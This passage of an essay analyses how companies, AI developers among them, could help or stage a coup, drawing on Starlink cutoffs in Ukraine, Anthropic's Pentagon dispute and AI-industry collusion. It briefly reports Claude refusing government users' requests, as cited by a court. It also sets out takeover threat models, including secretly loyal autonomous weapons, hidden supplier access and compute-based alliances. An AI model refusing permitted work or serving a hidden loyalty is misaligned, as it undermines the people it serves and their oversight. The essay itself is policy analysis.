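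Reuters reported a different shutdown at the end of that month. Three people familiar with the order said that Musk had told an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake, and that staff had deactivated at least a hundred terminals. A Ukrainian military official said the outage had stopped troops from surrounding a Russian position, although Ukraine later recaptured the area. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify any errors.

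In February 2026 SpaceX used its control of the Starlink network to help Ukraine. Russian troops had been using smuggled terminals and, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), had begun mounting them on attack drones. At Kyiv's request, SpaceX switched off all terminals in Ukraine except those on a list approved by the defence ministry. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, reported that Russian communications got worse, and The Star (2026) found some evidence that Russian forces were retreating in places.

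Ukraine then had its own service restricted in October 2026, when someone lowered the maximum speed at which a drone could stay connected to Starshield, the military version of Starlink. This made some attack and interceptor drones virtually useless. Musk and President Trump had both been angry about Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries. The Wall Street Journal's sources said Musk gave the order, according to Hindustan Times' *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*. However, sources cited in Banco and Slattery's *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) traced it to the White House.

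Musk said the US military and ultimately the president decided such limits. Trump said he was not responsible and did not think Musk was either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had given no directive, according to Gândul's *WSJ*. In late November, ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád* reported that it was still unclear who was responsible and that Democrats in Congress wanted an investigation.

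If Musk acted alone, a private citizen weakened a foreign army during a war. If the White House gave the order, it used his company as an instrument of foreign policy. The US government can pressure him, since it held about $22 billion in contracts with SpaceX in 2025, but it also needs him. When Trump threatened those contracts that year, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, though he soon backed down.

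SpaceX may be able to cut off an army or ground a drone, but it cannot order a brigade to occupy a ministry. Even so, Singh's account suggests that a communications company could greatly help plotters who already had troops. If it disconnected loyal units at the start of a coup, their officers could not find out how many others were still loyal, and might assume that the government had lost. The company could do this without any rival's cooperation. Armies can reduce the risk by using several independent networks, and *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) reports that militaries are looking for alternatives to Starlink.

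### Executives in uniform and companies under contract

Technology companies have also become closer to the American armed forces. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had previously led research at OpenAI. They joined a new unit, Detachment 201, to advise part-time on technology.

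The reserve commissions fit C. Wright Mills's account of ties between corporate and military leaders, since they let executives from different companies get to know generals and each other. But they give the executives no troops to command. Reserve officers also swear to support the Constitution and must obey lawful orders while on duty, so the commissions probably give the army more authority over the executives than the executives gain over the army.

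The following month, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Anthropic soon got into a dispute with the Pentagon over who would decide how the armed forces used its models.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic allowed the military to use its Claude models for many purposes, including weapons development, foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). It prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy.

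The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic's permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its officials thought a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. They became more worried when Anthropic raised concerns about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation overseas. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

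Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree, and the company refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and barred its contractors from using them in work for the department. Trump had already told other federal agencies to stop using them.

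Rival companies did not jointly refuse the Pentagon's terms. xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" standard, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Sam Altman publicly opposed the government's treatment of Anthropic. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in their personal capacities, as did several trade associations, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). But the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because it had other suppliers.

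Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The law in the California case concerned the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging a system, while the one in the Washington case covered manipulation by "any person".

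Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions". But he reasoned that because the company trains limits into Claude, a weapon that depended on the model might fail when soldiers needed it. The court also relied on instances in which Claude had refused requests from government users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment.

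Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor in Anthropic's position would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She thought Congress passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that was open about its safety limits.

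Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. One designation remains in force, and a permanent injunction blocks the other.

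The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November its technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said the company's terms ruled out weapons development, which conflicts with RedState's account. But the military had used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran, even after the talks collapsed.

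Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. But it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the most any company had raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Khodorkovsky lost his company and his freedom after defying his government, whereas Anthropic lost a customer but won one of its two lawsuits and kept the confidence of investors. Independent courts and private capital seem to make it much harder for a government to ruin a business leader.

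Military contracts probably make AI companies easier for the state to command, as long as the armed forces can switch suppliers. SpaceX has more bargaining power than Anthropic because there is no good substitute for Starlink. Competition between suppliers therefore protects the state against a company that wants to control the state's weapons.

But it may also remove a check on the government. After the September ruling, Michael wrote that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". This should reassure people who fear a coup by a company more than those who fear a coup by the president, because a president who wants to use AI against his opponents could claim the order is lawful and turn to a supplier that does not object.

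### What autonomous weapons would change

Singh's account of coups depends on soldiers who can hesitate. They may have careers to protect or friends on the other side, whereas an autonomous weapon follows whoever controls its software and has the authority to give it orders. This is why Forethought thinks machines could replace the soldiers a coup now needs. Plotters would have to secure control of the weapons, perhaps from a handful of people, instead of changing the expectations of hundreds of officers.

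Autonomous units could start a coup without outnumbering the human soldiers. In a hypothetical army of 100 units, each human commander joins a coup only after enough other units have. The boldest joins once he sees ten, the next once he sees eleven, and so on up to ninety-nine. If only nine autonomous units move, nobody follows and the coup fails, but if ten do, the boldest commander joins them, his decision brings in the next, and eventually the whole army changes sides. Real commanders would be less predictable, but a small force that is certain to move could start a coup that a larger, more hesitant one could not.

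Generals and heads of government would be best placed to use such weapons because they already have authority to command them. A company would need secret access that survived delivery and inspection, or control over updates essential to the army. If it succeeded, its position at home would resemble that of the East India Company in Bengal, where the Company's soldiers swore their oath to it.

Buying weapons from several suppliers would reduce the risk that the whole army is disloyal, but raise the risk that part of it is. If each of three suppliers has an independent 10 percent chance of having built a secret loyalty into its weapons, the chance that all three have done so is 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one has is 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single supplier. A disloyal third of the army might be enough to start a coup if the rest were human soldiers who follow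 the likely winner. If the rest were loyal machines, they would keep fighting for the government even if they heard that the coup had succeeded.

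## Whether the leading AI companies act as rivals or partners

Buying AI from several suppliers protects a government only if those suppliers are independent of each other. The leading AI companies compete hard for customers, but some also rent computers to their rivals or own shares in them. Since September 2026, several have also campaigned together for regulation.

### Few companies and short leads

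*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much compute leading American developers were using in December 2025. The figures are in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX has bought.

| Developer | H100 equivalents (median estimate) | 90 percent range | Share of the five |
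|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The last column divides each median by the sum of all five, not by the world's AI compute, most of which probably goes to other users, according to Epoch AI. If these five companies were the whole market, it would score about 2,200 on the standard concentration index. Five equal companies would score 2,000, and American competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. By this measure, the frontier is concentrated because it has few companies, none of which dominates.

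OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It estimates that Google owned the most. According to longform.social, Epoch's figures put Microsoft second with just under 3.5 million H100 equivalents and Amazon third with about 2.5 million.

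Newcomers would struggle to pay for as much computing as the leading AI companies use. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

No company has stayed ahead for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

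That count overstates how often the lead passes between companies, because it includes times when a company replaced its own leading model. The website Globaia, using the same index, counts 12 changes between companies since March 2023, or one every three or four months on average. All the leaders in that time have been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, and estimates that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026.

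These short leads are good evidence of real competition. Rapid innovation can also break up a cartel, as Ivaldi and colleagues showed, but in their example the loser goes out of business. An AI company that loses the lead usually keeps most of its customers and tries to regain it a few months later, so it still has a future in the market to protect.

The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reposted as *AI leaders beg* (2026). If companies hold back their best systems for longer, one of them could build a large lead that the index would not show.

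### What each tie lets a company control

Amazon and Google sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's Claude, and together they own 28 percent of Anthropic. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. Amazon and Google therefore cannot use their shares to replace Dario Amodei or tell him what to build.

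A non-voting stake can still affect how its owner competes, but probably not by much. Suppose a customer worth $100 million in profit switches from Claude to Google's Gemini. Google gains $100 million and loses $13.4 million on its share of Anthropic, so it is still $86.6 million better off. Investment funds that own equal shares of two rivals have much less reason to want either to win.

Cloud providers probably get more control over AI developers from their contracts than from their shares. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may put their own needs, or other customers' needs, ahead of its own. A developer that lost much of its computing capacity could not easily replace it.

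The cloud companies also learn commercial information that rivals normally keep from each other. Sales through their marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that this gives them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Such information would help a cartel, whose members need to know when somebody is undercutting them.

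OpenAI's ties to Microsoft have loosened. According to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), Microsoft gave up its control over OpenAI in a restructuring in October 2025. The restructuring left it with about 27 percent of the company, and its stake had fallen to 24 percent by September 2026. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The two companies' joint statement described an exclusive licence for Microsoft to OpenAI's intellectual property, but they revised their terms again in April 2026. CentrumXP reports that the new terms let OpenAI sell its models through Amazon's cloud and accept a large investment from Amazon.

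Microsoft also has a lot to lose from a quarrel with OpenAI. OpenAI brought it $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

Several companies have invested in more than one AI developer. Amazon and Microsoft have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Nvidia, which supplies chips to most of the industry, bought Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the stock market listing. A chip supplier can slow a developer's growth by selling to other customers first, but the chips it has already delivered keep working. Google depends less on Nvidia because it designs many of its own chips. Even Musk's SpaceX, which owns a competing developer, rents computers to Anthropic and Google.

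These ties matter for the argument that one company could use AI to seize power without any rival's help. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on computers that other companies can switch off, so their leaders would have to hide a plot from those companies or win them over. Google owns its data centres and develops frontier AI itself, so its leaders would not face this obstacle. Meta and SpaceX are in a similar position, though with less compute.

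### Agreement in public

The companies had begun to cooperate for commercial reasons before their public campaign for regulation. In April 2026, City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing information about rivals that copy their models by distillation, or training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. They shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. This was a mild case of rivals cooperating against a shared threat, since cheap Chinese models could force all three to lower their prices.

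On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked AI companies to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, adopt common safety standards, and support international coordination on the pace of progress. Sam Altman called the evaluators "a great idea" and said "we will do the same", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. Critics called the informal agreement a cartel.

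The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three largest developers had been privately discussing a joint organisation before Amodei's essay appeared. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the AI companies intend to launch theirs without government oversight, by early 2027 if all goes well (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

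The new body would write rules for reporting accidents, accredit auditors and decide which models need testing, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site that relays The Information's reporting. Some people in the industry worry that the body's standards will become a barrier to competitors, especially those that publish open-weight models.

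A larger group of companies agreed on much less on 29 September, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord. The 308-word accord calls for each company to monitor its models, set up an internal verification team, accept an external auditor and put a board committee in charge. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already did these things and that the AI developers had publicly called for stricter rules.

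The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met administration officials. They promised to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Olson would have expected three companies to get further than six, though the other three also wanted less regulation from the start.

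Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that Anthropic and OpenAI made separate new proposals on 30 November. Anthropic's Amodei suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

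A 60-day pause is longer than the seven weeks a typical model spends at the top of Epoch's index. A leading company would therefore expect to lose its lead if it paused alone, but could keep it if everyone else paused too. This is a collective action problem, and Amodei wants the government to solve it by punishing anyone who breaks the agreement, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

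Companies may still slow down a little on their own. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow frontier AI development by itself, beyond admitting outside evaluators. But Amodei said in his November essay that Anthropic had postponed some releases and delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing automatically, but they weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements, including common technical standards. Rivals may lobby together. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railway companies had not broken antitrust law by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt truckers. The AI companies can therefore jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all down, even if they hope it will hurt smaller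 competitors.

A private agreement to slow down would be much riskier legally. In 1969 the US government accused the large American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to make such agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

Antitrust law also limits what companies can do through standards bodies. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires. The company and other steel companies had packed a private standards association's meeting to vote down plastic conduit. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face a similar case if its founders used safety tests to exclude cheaper models.

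The companies and some politicians seem to disagree about whether the companies need new antitrust protection. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need an antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*. Jordan Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July to create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. Both sides could be right, since sharing warnings is easier to defend than agreeing to delay products, but an explicit exemption would reassure cautious lawyers.

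Lawful cooperation can also serve the companies' interests. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can afford audits that small ones cannot. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has made a similar complaint. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says that many of the safety concerns are "very genuinely held" but that companies facing cheap rivals also have a commercial motive.

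If the critics are right, the companies have found a legal way to benefit from acting together. That would fit the view that business leaders don't need to seize the state, because they can often get what they want by asking it for rules.

### Elections, lawsuits and Meta's objections

Before September, the largest AI companies and their leaders had been fighting over regulation. In the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, the political group Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, who had sponsored a state law on the safety of frontier AI. The group's funders included Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic had given $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which wants stricter rules and whose affiliate supported Bores. Mukunda estimates that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on the race for this one seat.

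This political conflict between people at competing companies was real, but it did not last. Within months, Brockman had signed the White House accord alongside Amodei and co-written OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. OpenAI also dropped its opposition to safety bills in California, according to AI Central. Political differences may not keep AI companies apart, because those differences can shrink quickly when the companies feel threatened.

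Meta has objected more consistently. 李 reports that the White House drafted an executive order for a regulator run jointly by government and industry, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. Opposition from two companies was enough to stall a plan that the other three wanted, though Meta and Nvidia later signed the voluntary accord.

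Some of the companies have acted directly against each other. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it in 2024 over its plans to become a conventional business, and his company xAI sued it the next year for allegedly stealing trade secrets. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, OpenAI and xAI accepted contracts of their own.

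These disputes make a secret alliance of all the companies hard to imagine, but some could still cooperate, and a plot would need only those whose leaders got along. Musk has been in a legal battle with OpenAI, for example, but he endorsed Amodei's essay and his company rents computers to Anthropic.

### Whether public agreement could become secret agreement

The standards talks have given executives of rival companies a respectable reason to meet regularly. Domhoff would probably expect them to grow to trust each other, as members of the policy groups he studied do. If one of them wanted to propose a conspiracy, he or she would know whom to approach, and another meeting between the companies would not seem unusual.

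But a joint promise about safety requires much less trust than a plot to seize power. If OpenAI failed to admit outside evaluators, Anthropic could complain in public or stop admitting its own. Plotters who were betrayed would have no such remedy. Amodei's demand for a law also suggests that he does not trust his competitors to keep even a lawful agreement that they have all praised.

The companies have not kept secrets very well either. When Lehane said on 15 September that the three companies had been working together for several weeks, sources had already described the talks to The Information. This is weak evidence about a coup, because people guard a harmless plan less carefully than a crime. Still, many employees at these companies talk to journalists, and until AI can replace them, any plot that used the companies' models would need help from some of those employees.

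If the companies did keep a plot secret, they might be able to share power afterwards. In December 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used about as much computing power as 4.5 million H100 chips provide. OpenAI used 39 percent of this, Google DeepMind 35 percent and Anthropic 26 percent. If each company's share of power matched its share of computing power, no one company could expel the other two, and in Acemoglu and colleagues' model the three would stay together. Adding Meta and SpaceXAI would make the group unstable, because three of the five could expel the other two.

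So the three companies founding the standards body could also rule together, by this very simple measure. The calculation is little cause for alarm, because controlling compute does not give a company command of soldiers, Epoch's estimates are uncertain, and Amazon or Microsoft could cut off a company that rents their computers. But it does show that having only a few companies at the frontier, with none dominant, does not prevent a stable alliance.

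### Posner's prediction

In 2024 Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, predicted that a handful of AI companies would almost inevitably collude. Whether he was right depends on what counts as collusion.

If it means any agreement among rivals to act together for shared gain, he was proved right within two years. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI share information to protect themselves from cheaper competitors, and they are building an organisation that would help decide which models need testing. As he expected, only a few companies were involved.

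There is no good public evidence so far that the leading AI companies are fixing prices or agreeing to hold back products. On 7 October, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, which it says costs about 75 percent less to run than the previous version. Lower prices don't prove that companies are competing, because a cartel whose costs were falling could cut prices and still make more money. But open-weight models only four months behind the frontier would make a cartel hard to sustain, since customers could switch to them if prices rose. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies, but AI Central says the inquiry concerns disclosure and the containment of AI agents, not prices.

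"All but inevitable" therefore seems too strong a description of the kind of collusion that antitrust law prohibits. Posner's prediction would be much more plausible if the new standards body set tests that only its founders could afford, or if the companies began delaying releases together without waiting for a law.
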